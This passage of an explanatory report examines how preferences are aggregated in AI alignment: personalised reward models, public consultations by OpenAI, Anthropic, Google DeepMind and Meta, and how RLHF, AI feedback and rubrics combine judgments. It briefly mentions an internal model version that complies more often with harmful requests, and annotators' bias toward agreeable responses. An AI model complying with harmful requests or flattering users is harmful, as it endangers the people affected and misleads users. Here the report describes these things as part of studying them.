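Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users of this kind. When one type cared only about helpfulness and the other only about honesty, a small model with profiles predicted 75% of choices correctly, and an ordinary reward model predicted 50%. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so a model with one score for everybody had little chance of doing better than random guessing. Real users are less consistent than the simulated ones and don't fall neatly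 into two or four types.

They also faced the problem that rewards for different people are not on the same scale. To solve it, they replace each reward with the person's average chance of preferring that response to the others, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is a Borda score for one person. A developer could use it to compare groups in MaxMin-RLHF, though it still cannot show that one person cares more than another.

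*PAL*, a related framework by Daiwei Chen, Yi Chen and colleagues (2024), places people and responses in a common space, where each person prefers the response closest to their ideal point. Because everyone shares this space, the system needs only a few comparisons to place a new user. Chen and colleagues report accuracy competitive with strong existing reward models on text summaries and generated images.

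Learning from each person's choices also avoids assuming that people of the same age, religion or country want the same thing. PRISM gives some reason for caution about that assumption, because participants' identities predicted only part of what they talked about, and people of different backgrounds often raised the same subjects.

### The case against splitting

In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that models that learn what each person likes could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. They cite calls to limit such personalisation. The 2025 paper gives the same concern as a reason to train a handful of models instead of one per user. The risk is plausible, but neither paper measures it. Training only a handful of models would not remove it if each user always chose the one closest to their own opinions.

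People may also prefer things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention users who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence of harm. A personal profile would record this preference as readily as one for short answers.

The strongest objection to personalized models is that they also affect people other than the user. If a landlord's assistant learns that the landlord likes to send threatening letters, the tenant has to live with the result but contributed nothing to the profile. A shared model trained on the judgments of both landlords and tenants would at least give tenants some influence. The more a system acts in the world instead of just answering questions, the more often this problem will arise.

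Separate systems can also work against each other. Suppose two colleagues each have an assistant that tries to book the only meeting room for nine o'clock. Even if both assistants serve their owners perfectly, only one can get the room, and it will probably be the faster or more aggressive one. Personalisation has then moved the conflict from training to use, where there may be no fair rule for resolving it.

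Some institutions need to give everyone the same answer. If a tax office's chatbot told one person that an expense was deductible and another that it was not, because their profiles differed, it would treat them unequally. A public body must also be able to defend its answers to people who dislike them. It may adapt the language or level of detail to each person, but it must apply the same rule to everyone.

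### Common limits

Even a developer that trains a separate model for every user must decide what no model may do. People disagree about where these limits belong, and a user's own preferences cannot determine them, because the limits exist partly to protect others. The developer still needs a rule for combining people's views, such as taking the median of the limits they propose. It also needs a default for users who have given no feedback and, if it trains models for groups, a way to resolve disagreements within each group.

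Technical choices can set these limits without anyone noticing. Halpern and colleagues show that, to exclude extreme views, a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population and still keep the set fairly well calibrated. Suppose 5% of annotators disagree with the other 95% on every comparison. The minority's reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 95% of the time, so a developer could easily classify it as an outlier. Removing it would add only 0.0025 to the average squared error. These numbers are the same whether the minority wants instructions for violence or answers that respect its religion. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to judge harm separately.

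Separate profiles make the most sense when the choice mainly affects the user, as with tone, length or help with a private decision. A small set of models suits questions that have several defensible answers and where readers gain from seeing more than one, such as a request for arguments about immigration. Halpern and colleagues add that on the most sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reproducing the split in public opinion. When a system's action binds several people, it is hard to avoid having one policy and an openly stated rule. Training for the worst-served group is then most attractive if a small group could lose a great deal, as with errors in a medical service, and least attractive if the groups differ only in taste.

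## How AI developers consulted the public

Since 2023, several AI developers have asked members of the public how a model should behave by default and what it should refuse to do. Some used a published formula to combine the answers, while others left most of the combining to their own staff. None gave the public the final decision about its models.

### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome" through a transparent procedure.

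Applicants could choose the procedure, and OpenAI mentioned majority voting, elected representatives, delegated votes and randomly chosen juries as examples. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its code and findings. The eight suggested questions included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes and when it should give medical, financial or legal advice. OpenAI cared more about finding better ways to reach answers than about the answers themselves, and it said the results would not bind it, at least for now.

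Voting theorists were involved early. OpenAI thanked Ariel Procaccia in the announcement and later listed him and three Harvard doctoral students on its page for the winning teams' demonstration day. Procaccia and one of the students, Itai Shapira, later co-wrote the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues.

OpenAI and outside experts chose the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. The company's summary of the results, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), describes several ways of combining opinions:

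- The Inclusive.AI team gave participants voting tokens to spread over many statements, so that they could show how strongly they felt. It found that people consider a method fairer and more democratic if it records strength of feeling and gives everyone an equal say.
- The Generative Social Choice team used mathematical theory to pick out a few positions that show the range of opinion and some common ground.
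- The Collective Dialogues team looked for guidelines that opposing political groups would all support. Every guideline from its American participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, including those on vaccine information.

The Collective Dialogues team also found a problem with majority voting. Each of its sessions included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop assistants from answering certain questions. They were too few to change the outcome, which they strongly disagreed with. Requiring support from every party does not solve this, because a guideline could still pass with up to 28% of a party's supporters rejecting it.

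Teams also found two problems with the opinions they collected that a better voting rule would not correct. Many found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer that asks only once may train a model on views people soon drop. Some also found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, and that more optimistic people tended to be more supportive of how models behave.

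OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in its models, and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. It did not commit to any of the ten methods.

### A constitution from public votes

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to train a language model using input from members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the method's two main stages. The researchers first used Polis, an online platform for deliberation, to turn public preferences into a constitution. They then used Constitutional AI to fine-tune the model to follow it. Saffron Huang, the nonprofit's co-director, attended the Berkeley workshop two months after the results came out.

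About 1,000 American adults took part, in a sample that the researchers designed to be representative. Polis users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and they can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added more than 1,000 and cast over 38,000 votes.

Polis sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. The researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus to decide which statements had enough support. For a statement s, the measure is

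C(s) = the product, over all groups g, of (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2),

where N_g is the number of people in group g who voted on the statement and A_g is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme value. When many people have voted, each factor is close to the share of the group that agrees.

Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. A first statement has the support of 95% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one, while a second has 65% support in both. The first has more support overall (84% to 65%), but the second scores higher (about 0.42 to 0.38). The rule gives the two groups equal weight despite their sizes. It ranks statements in the same order as the geometric mean of the groups' approval rates, which is the welfare function at α = 1 in Sorensen and colleagues' family. A small group can therefore keep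 a statement out of the constitution, but only if the software identifies it as a group.

Anyone can inspect this rule, although it came from a deliberation platform rather than the literature on Arrow's theorem. Staff judgment also affected the result, both before and after the vote. The researchers removed statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or impossible to implement, merged similar ideas, and reworded the remaining statements as instructions for comparing two responses. The resulting constitution had 75 principles, and about half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

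The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two performed about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. Their answers also reflected similar political views. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine social categories, including age, disability and religion.

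The comparison shows that a developer can use public input without making a model less capable. It provides little evidence about the effect of the voting rule, because the two constitutions differed in many principles. To isolate that effect, a researcher could train another model on the statements with the largest overall majorities and compare it with the one trained on group-aware consensus.

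### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's project had the closest connection to voting theory, but its purpose was to help people agree, and it did not set a chatbot's values. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. It works in several steps:

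1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements of the group's common view.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. The members criticise the statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised one.

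The Schulze method ranks options using head-to-head contests. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a path from A to C, and its strength is the fewest votes any winner received in the contests along it. One option ranks above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back.

For the 23 ballots from earlier, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13, and C beats A with 15. B's path to A runs through C and has strength 13, while A's path to B has strength 12, so B ranks above A. B's path to C also has strength 13, while C's path to B through A has strength 12. The final ranking is B, C, A, the same as under ranked pairs.

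This rule suits the task well because it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one and is independent of clones, the near-identical options that a language model will probably produce when it writes many drafts. However, the ballots are a reward model's predictions, so these guarantees apply to the members' predicted preferences, not their actual ones. The members express their own views when they rate and criticise the result.

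The experiments involved 5,734 participants. Group members preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose after the discussion. The researchers replicated their findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British residents. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the experiments do not show that the system would do better than an experienced facilitator. Because the experiments tested the whole system, it is also unclear how much the Schulze method contributed.

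Meta held community forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the first forum on generative AI, in 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The organisers polled them before and after. The polls measured how support for each proposal changed but included no rule for turning the answers into a policy, so Meta had to do that itself. The company's researchers later moved closer to voting theory with a dataset of preferences from five countries. *Community Alignment*, which documents the dataset, points out that having several annotators judge the same prompts makes methods based on social choice possible.

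### Public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI's own consultations concerned the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The company had begun pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025, when it announced a new version of the document in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It published its main results in *Collective alignment* in August 2025.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. They did not read the Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is a matter of opinion, ranked four responses to each prompt, and gave reasons.

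To compare these choices with the Spec, the researchers had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by how well they followed it. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

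The 80% figure doesn't show how agreement varied between people. Everybody could agree with the ranker 80% of the time, or 80% of people could always agree and the other 20% never. OpenAI also warns that the ranker's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's general knowledge of what people like. Researchers could check this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec.

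OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared instead of using a voting rule to turn the rankings into amendments. It tried two ways of drafting proposals. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements between participants and the ranker, suggested new wording, and kept suggestions that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, and a model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported them.

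The researcher picked up points that the automated method missed, such as how much importance participants would attach to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the answers of a much larger group as carefully. With either method, employees revised the proposals during internal review. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

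Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report what happened to three proposals:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
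| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and safeguards needed first |

OpenAI (2025) published the adopted wording two months later in a version of the Spec. Under it, a model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it should offer relevant information and general arguments without tailoring its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

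All three decisions were consistent with what OpenAI already intended. The adopted change made explicit a permission that the Spec already gave in more general terms. According to OwnYourAI, support for erotica also matched the company's earlier position. Only the proposal on tailored political content went against an existing principle, and OpenAI rejected it. The company had said it would be less likely to change rules at the higher levels of authority in the Spec. The rule on political manipulation is at the "root" level, which users cannot override.

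### Criteria written by the crowd

The participants had also rated criteria for a good response, and OpenAI researchers published these ratings as a dataset in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which values lay behind people's choices, since a ranking shows only which response they preferred. The project is directly linked to the pluralists through Mitchell Gordon, who had also co-written the *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and helped to organise its workshops.

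For each prompt, participants rated six criteria on a scale from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (a response should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the data contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The researchers published the formula they used to combine the ratings. If a response meets a criterion, its score changes by

(average rating) × n^(1/4),

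where n is the number of people who rated the criterion. They add up these amounts and divide by the highest total that a response could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only slightly. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it is worth 12 points. If one person writes a new criterion and rates it 10, it is worth 10 points, because nobody else saw it and could vote it down. Averaging also hides conflict. If half of the participants rate a criterion 8 and the other half −8, it counts for nothing, just like a criterion that nobody cares about.

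Hitzig and colleagues kept the full list of criteria, including those that contradicted each other, but also made a short list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the response to cover only those advantages, while others wanted it to discuss gender equality or the Islamic context. The short list includes gender equality but leaves out the Islamic context and the request to avoid moral or religious commentary. A language model did part of the selection, and people reviewed it. The researchers acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

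They tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of the 982 people who ranked these responses, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. When two responses had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the order of the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Individual choices are harder to predict because people disagree, and the combined ranking leaves most of that disagreement out.

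The researchers produced the combined ranking by averaging each response's position in people's rankings. For complete rankings, this is the Borda count. With the 23 ballots from earlier, C has an average position of 1.91, B 1.96 and A 2.13, so the Borda ranking is C, B, A. The researchers describe the step as averaging positions, not as a choice between voting rules. With only three responses to rank, another rule could have produced a different "crowd" for the scores to match whenever opinion was closely divided.

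Hitzig and colleagues then used the criteria to compare existing GPT-5 models. The models that reason before they answer fit the crowd's criteria better than the ordinary chat models did. An internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. The researchers present the scores as a diagnostic tool and say a higher score is not always better, because the crowd's criteria can conflict with principles such as safety. They also released the raw ratings so that others could try different ways of combining them.

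### Consultation without binding force

Critics have long objected when institutions ask people for their views but remain free to ignore them. In her 1969 essay *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism if nothing assures people that their views will count. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2023, when it listed "participation washing" among the things that can undermine a democratic process. LLMBase makes the same criticism of the Model Spec project, concluding that the provider, not the people it surveyed, retains ultimate authority. Kasirzadeh's warning about value-washing is similar. The philosophical objection that hired annotators are not an electorate also applies to survey participants.

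OpenAI gave several reasons for making the decision itself. The study recorded individuals' preferences on specific prompts, and participants may not have considered wider social effects, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. The reviewers also had to consider whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, and whether a change would fit safety policy and product plans. The company concluded that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert advice.

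The argument about scale is a good one, as the example of the 41-year-old father shows, but it applies partly because of how OpenAI designed the study. The researchers could have explained the risk of mass manipulation to participants and then asked them about the rule itself. Citizens' assemblies work this way, as did several of the projects that OpenAI funded in 2023. If a majority had still wanted tailored political content after hearing the case against it, OpenAI would have had to defend its refusal on other grounds.

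A developer could also keep a veto and still give the public some real power. It could announce in advance which rules are open to change, how much support a proposal needs, and how soon the company must publish its reasons if it refuses. It could keep rules on weapons or child safety outside the vote. People would then know before they took part what their answers could change, and outsiders could count how often the company overruled them. OpenAI went some way towards this by reporting which kinds of proposal it had refused and why, but it set no threshold beforehand.

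OpenAI's consultations have become narrower since the grants. In 2023 it wanted groups that would deliberate and reach a decision, but in 2025 people ranked responses on their own and employees decided what to do with the results. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company is still investing in collective alignment and has made many changes in response to public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an amendment, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

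The public constitution, meanwhile, has remained in use as research material, most recently in the 2026 experiment by Sana and colleagues.

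## What reached the training of deployed models

OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec was separate from everyday post-training, in which engineers turn a model that predicts text into a usable product. Voting theorists aimed most of their proposals at post-training. The fullest reaction from someone who does this work comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model OLMo at the Allen Institute for AI. He also co-wrote the position paper, so he is not a neutral source.

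### Lambert's reaction

In *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* (2024), an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert wrote that the Berkeley workshop left him "totally humbled" and that he had not known whole subfields of economics studied the problems he cared about. He had gone mainly to talk to other scientists, including Hailey Schoelkopf and Anca Dragan, whom he describes as "at Gemini", Google's family of models. The workshop therefore reached at least one person linked to a large developer.

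He came away asking whether several people should judge the same response and whether every prompt should get the same number of annotators. He suggested adding a short sign-in form to the annotation software so that a reward model could take an annotator's characteristics into account. But he admitted that he was still learning the material in his own paper. He found the categories in the *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* "much more tractable" for academic work on RLHF.

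By 2026 Lambert had become less interested in social choice. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, he still teaches Arrow's theorem and recommends the position paper, but he calls social choice one of the "rabbit holes I used to spend more time in". He also says that RLHF began as a way to align models with human preferences and has drifted towards making them effective. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* he calls this "empirical alignment", which means improving a model at specific skills instead of measuring how well it matches specific values. The publisher Manning's page for the chapter *The Nature of Preferences* similarly describes RLHF in practice as working on "more tractable problems of style and performance".

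An engineer who wants clearer explanations or better code seldom has to settle a conflict of values, which may explain why voting theory came to seem less urgent. Lambert, however, writes that conflicts over combining preferences are central to building RLHF datasets, and he recommends the nature of preferences to his students as an academic problem. He works at a research institute, and his view may not be typical of engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

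Social choice theory has also reached company researchers and students, but this does not show that a developer has used a deliberately chosen voting rule to train a released chatbot. Daniel Halpern, who co-wrote the papers on axioms and pairwise calibration, gives Google Research as his affiliation in the 2026 survey. Researchers at Meta have worked with voting theorists on simulated representatives, and Google DeepMind built a voting rule into the Habermas Machine. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, covers the subject in four 50-minute lectures, including Arrow's theorem and its implications for RLHF.

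### What happens to disagreement

Halpern and colleagues cite eight works for their claim that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice in each comparison. Three are by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and date from 2020 to 2022, while the others are mostly academic methods, reviews and critiques. These works are reasonable evidence about early RLHF but weak evidence about the models of 2026. The claim also fits InstructGPT poorly, because most of its comparisons had only one annotator and therefore no majority.

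Developers have also discarded information about how strongly annotators prefer one response over another. For its early work on Claude, Anthropic asked annotators to compare two responses on an eight-point scale. According to Lambert's chapter on preference data, the researchers reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before fitting the reward model. Lambert says in his lecture that almost everyone does this.

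Reducing graded marks to a winner and a loser can change the result. Suppose three annotators compare responses A and B on a scale from 1 ("A is much better") to 8 ("B is much better"), and mark 1, 5 and 5. B wins by two votes to one, but the average mark is 3.7, which is on A's side of the midpoint of 4.5. The average isn't necessarily the better answer, because it assumes that people use the scale alike. Still, part of the problem Gölz and colleagues describe, that comparisons reveal too little about how strongly people prefer one response, comes from how engineers process the data. Engineers who kept the original marks could study this part without hiring anyone.

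Companies and their data suppliers settle many conflicts before annotation begins by agreeing on detailed instructions that cover difficult cases and set priorities. If the instructions put truthfulness above kindness, an annotator who prefers a kinder but less truthful answer has made a mistake, whatever their values. Companies normally keep these instructions private. OpenAI released the ones for InstructGPT and later deleted them, according to Lambert, who has put a recovered copy online.

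Companies then filter the data. Lambert says a typical contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and that much of the early data is discarded for poor quality as the two sides narrow their goals and methods. If quality includes agreement with the company's instructions, filtering probably removes some sincere dissent along with careless work, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

Outsiders can check very little about how companies train deployed models on human preferences. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. Contracts often forbid developers who buy such data from publishing it. Industrial RLHF is also closed, so outsiders can't test whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received. Mishra wanted developers to name their voting rule in the model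 card, which would fill part of this gap. Until they do, outsiders can't distinguish a company that chose its rule carefully from one that never considered the question, so a developer's silence is not evidence that it has no rule.

### AI feedback and automatic checks

Human annotators also do less of the judging than they did in 2022. AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses, eventually became the default, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 7*. He estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, and one from a model less than a cent. Here is what that would mean for 33,000 comparisons, a number borrowed from the InstructGPT prompts:

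| Who judges | One judgment per comparison | Nine judgments per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People | $33,000 to $330,000 | About $300,000 to $3 million |
| A language model | Under $330 | Under $3,000 |

Lambert writes in his chapter on synthetic data that models have largely taken over writing example answers from people, but that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact mix of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is unknown.

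Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback: human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's judgments have little noise and more bias. The difference matters for any voting rule. Nine people judging a contested answer will probably disagree, while one model judging it nine times will mostly repeat itself, so its nine votes will look like a consensus. A developer could ask the model to play nine different people, as in several proposals for simulated juries, but the result depends on how well it imitates them.

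Some recent research, which Lambert cites, finds that it works best to have a model judge most comparisons and people judge the hard ones. If the hard comparisons are the ones people disagree about, human judgments would be concentrated where the choice of aggregation rule matters most. But comparisons may also be hard for other reasons, such as needing expert knowledge.

For many tasks a developer doesn't need a judge, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. Lambert gives a similar example for preference data. An engineer asks a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, asks again without that condition, and records the first answer as preferred. Code can confirm that the first answer is in lowercase, so annotators don't need to vote.

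Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging responses to a particular prompt or task, fall between automatic checks and open-ended comparisons. Manning describes Constitutional AI and rubrics as the basis of many leading training pipelines, with people still responsible for setting the objectives. A rubric breaks a vague judgment into smaller ones that a model can make more reliably, but somebody has to set the weights, which serve as an aggregation rule with criteria in place of voters. Suppose a user asks why they feel tired, and the rubric gives 4 points for listing possible causes, 3 for recommending a doctor and 2 for reassurance. A response that only lists causes gets 4 points and loses to one that gets 5 for recommending a doctor and reassuring the user. If listing causes is worth 6 points instead, the order reverses.

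Developers do use explicit formulas to combine conflicting sources when the sources are other models. In multi-teacher distillation, a student model learns from several specialised teachers, such as one for mathematics and one for code. Lambert names Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as models trained with several teachers. In his general formula, the student π minimises

w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + … + wₙ · KL(π ‖ πₙ),

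where π₁ to πₙ are the teachers and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1 and may vary with the prompt. The divergence is the same measure that RLHF uses to keep a policy near its base model.

When words are considered one at a time, the best solution gives each possible word a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. A teacher that gives a word a very low probability therefore has a lot of influence. Suppose there are two equally weighted teachers and only two possible words. If one teacher gives the first word 50% and the other gives it 1%, the student gives it about 9%, whereas a simple average would be about 26%. Social choice theorists would recognise this as an aggregation rule, although engineers set the weights to combine skills, not to represent anyone's values.

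### Whether the choice has disappeared or moved

One conclusion these changes support is that combining annotators' comparisons now matters less, because those comparisons are a smaller part of training. Another is that the collective choice has moved to whoever writes the document that guides the model and whoever or whatever interprets it. Halpern and colleagues take the second view of Constitutional AI, which they say has the same aggregation problem "one level up".

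The first conclusion is mostly right for mathematics and code, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how many annotators like it. People may still disagree about which tasks are worth training for, but that question is much broader than which of two responses should get the higher reward.

On contested subjects, however, Anthropic's 2026 constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how the companies' models should behave, and the companies control the text. When participants in OpenAI's survey favoured more political content tailored to particular people, the company kept its rule against such content. Annotators are supposed to apply a rule like this once it is in place, so counting their votes differently should not overturn it. The people who approve the document now decide such questions.

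When two principles in a constitution conflict in a way their drafters did not foresee, the model used as the judge also determines which one takes priority. Buyl and colleagues found that language models differ in which principles they prioritize, so two developers could adopt the same constitution, use different models to apply it, and reward different answers. A developer could measure this effect by training models with the same constitution but different judges, then comparing their answers to disputed prompts.

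Earlier human comparisons have not disappeared entirely from training. A model now used to evaluate responses may have been trained on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledged about the model that ranked answers for its survey. Its ratings may then reflect how an earlier team combined its annotators' preferences.

Those verdicts can also spread between organisations. Lambert says that many new RLHF teams avoid collecting human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead, and that makers of open models commonly train them on the output of closed ones. A team may therefore never hire an annotator or choose an aggregation rule and still train a model that reflects the results of another organisation's choices. This is an inference from how the training works, and measuring it would require tracing a particular preference from one model to the next.

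One advantage of written documents over pooled comparisons is that anyone can read a published rule about political persuasion and argue against it, while a reward model's parameters are unreadable even when a developer releases them. But reading the rule doesn't tell an outsider whether the model follows it. Lambert, discussing the Model Spec in particular, describes the link from training data to behaviour as "largely unaudited".

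### Why uptake has been limited

Lambert does not say why voting theory had little effect on his own field, but one likely reason is cost, judging from how the work is organised. Extra judgments cost money, and they lose some of their value as the model changes, because preference data work best when the responses come from the current version of the model being trained or a closely related one. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and a developer that wanted nine annotators per comparison would have had to pay for them at each stage.

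But cost cannot be the whole explanation. Lambert thinks companies likely spend millions of dollars on preference data that never contributes to a final model. A large developer could afford several annotators per comparison, at least for the small share of prompts where values conflict, if it expected a clear benefit.

Engineers also have more pressing faults to correct in the same data. Annotators tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and responses that agree with them. If most annotators share one of these biases, the Borda count and ranked pairs will both reproduce it. Better instructions for annotators or a correction for length will help more, and the improvement is easier to see.

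The usual tests can penalise a reward model for representing disagreement. Engineers often measure how accurately the model predicts which of two responses people preferred. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to y′ and each test label comes from one person chosen at random. A model that always predicts y is right 60% of the time, while one that predicts y 60% of the time and y′ 40% of the time is right only 52% of the time. A team that chooses by accuracy will therefore reject the model that represents the minority's view. Lambert has a related complaint, that this kind of accuracy is "a proxy for a proxy", since what matters is the resulting chatbot.

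Results so far give developers of deployed models little reason to change their tests. Procaccia and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their correction for near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues did not train one with their sets of reward models. Sana and colleagues trained language models but tried only one panel. An engineer with a limited budget would have to take much of the benefit on trust. This limited evidence seems a stronger reason than cost to leave the tests unchanged, because it would remain a problem if annotation were free.

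Companies will pay for votes that help them sell a product. According to Lambert's lecture, Arena, which grew out of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of offering businesses tests that compare models by preference. Developers learn from these votes which model people prefer, but they still decide what the model may say. They would lose that freedom under a binding rule for combining public judgments.

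Developers' desire to keep control over the product is another plausible reason, though the evidence is indirect. A developer that announced its aggregation rule in advance would have to accept results it disliked or explain why it overruled them. Keeping the instructions, data and filtering private avoids that choice and protects data that companies regard as a competitive advantage.

A developer could test whether the rule for combining annotators' judgments matters without giving up any control. It could keep each annotator's identity and original marks, fit reward models to the same data under two or three rules, and train a chatbot with each model. If users and annotators could not tell the chatbots apart even on disputed subjects, the engineers' neglect of voting theory would look reasonable. The main added expenses would be computing time and paying several annotators to mark a few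 hundred contested prompts.
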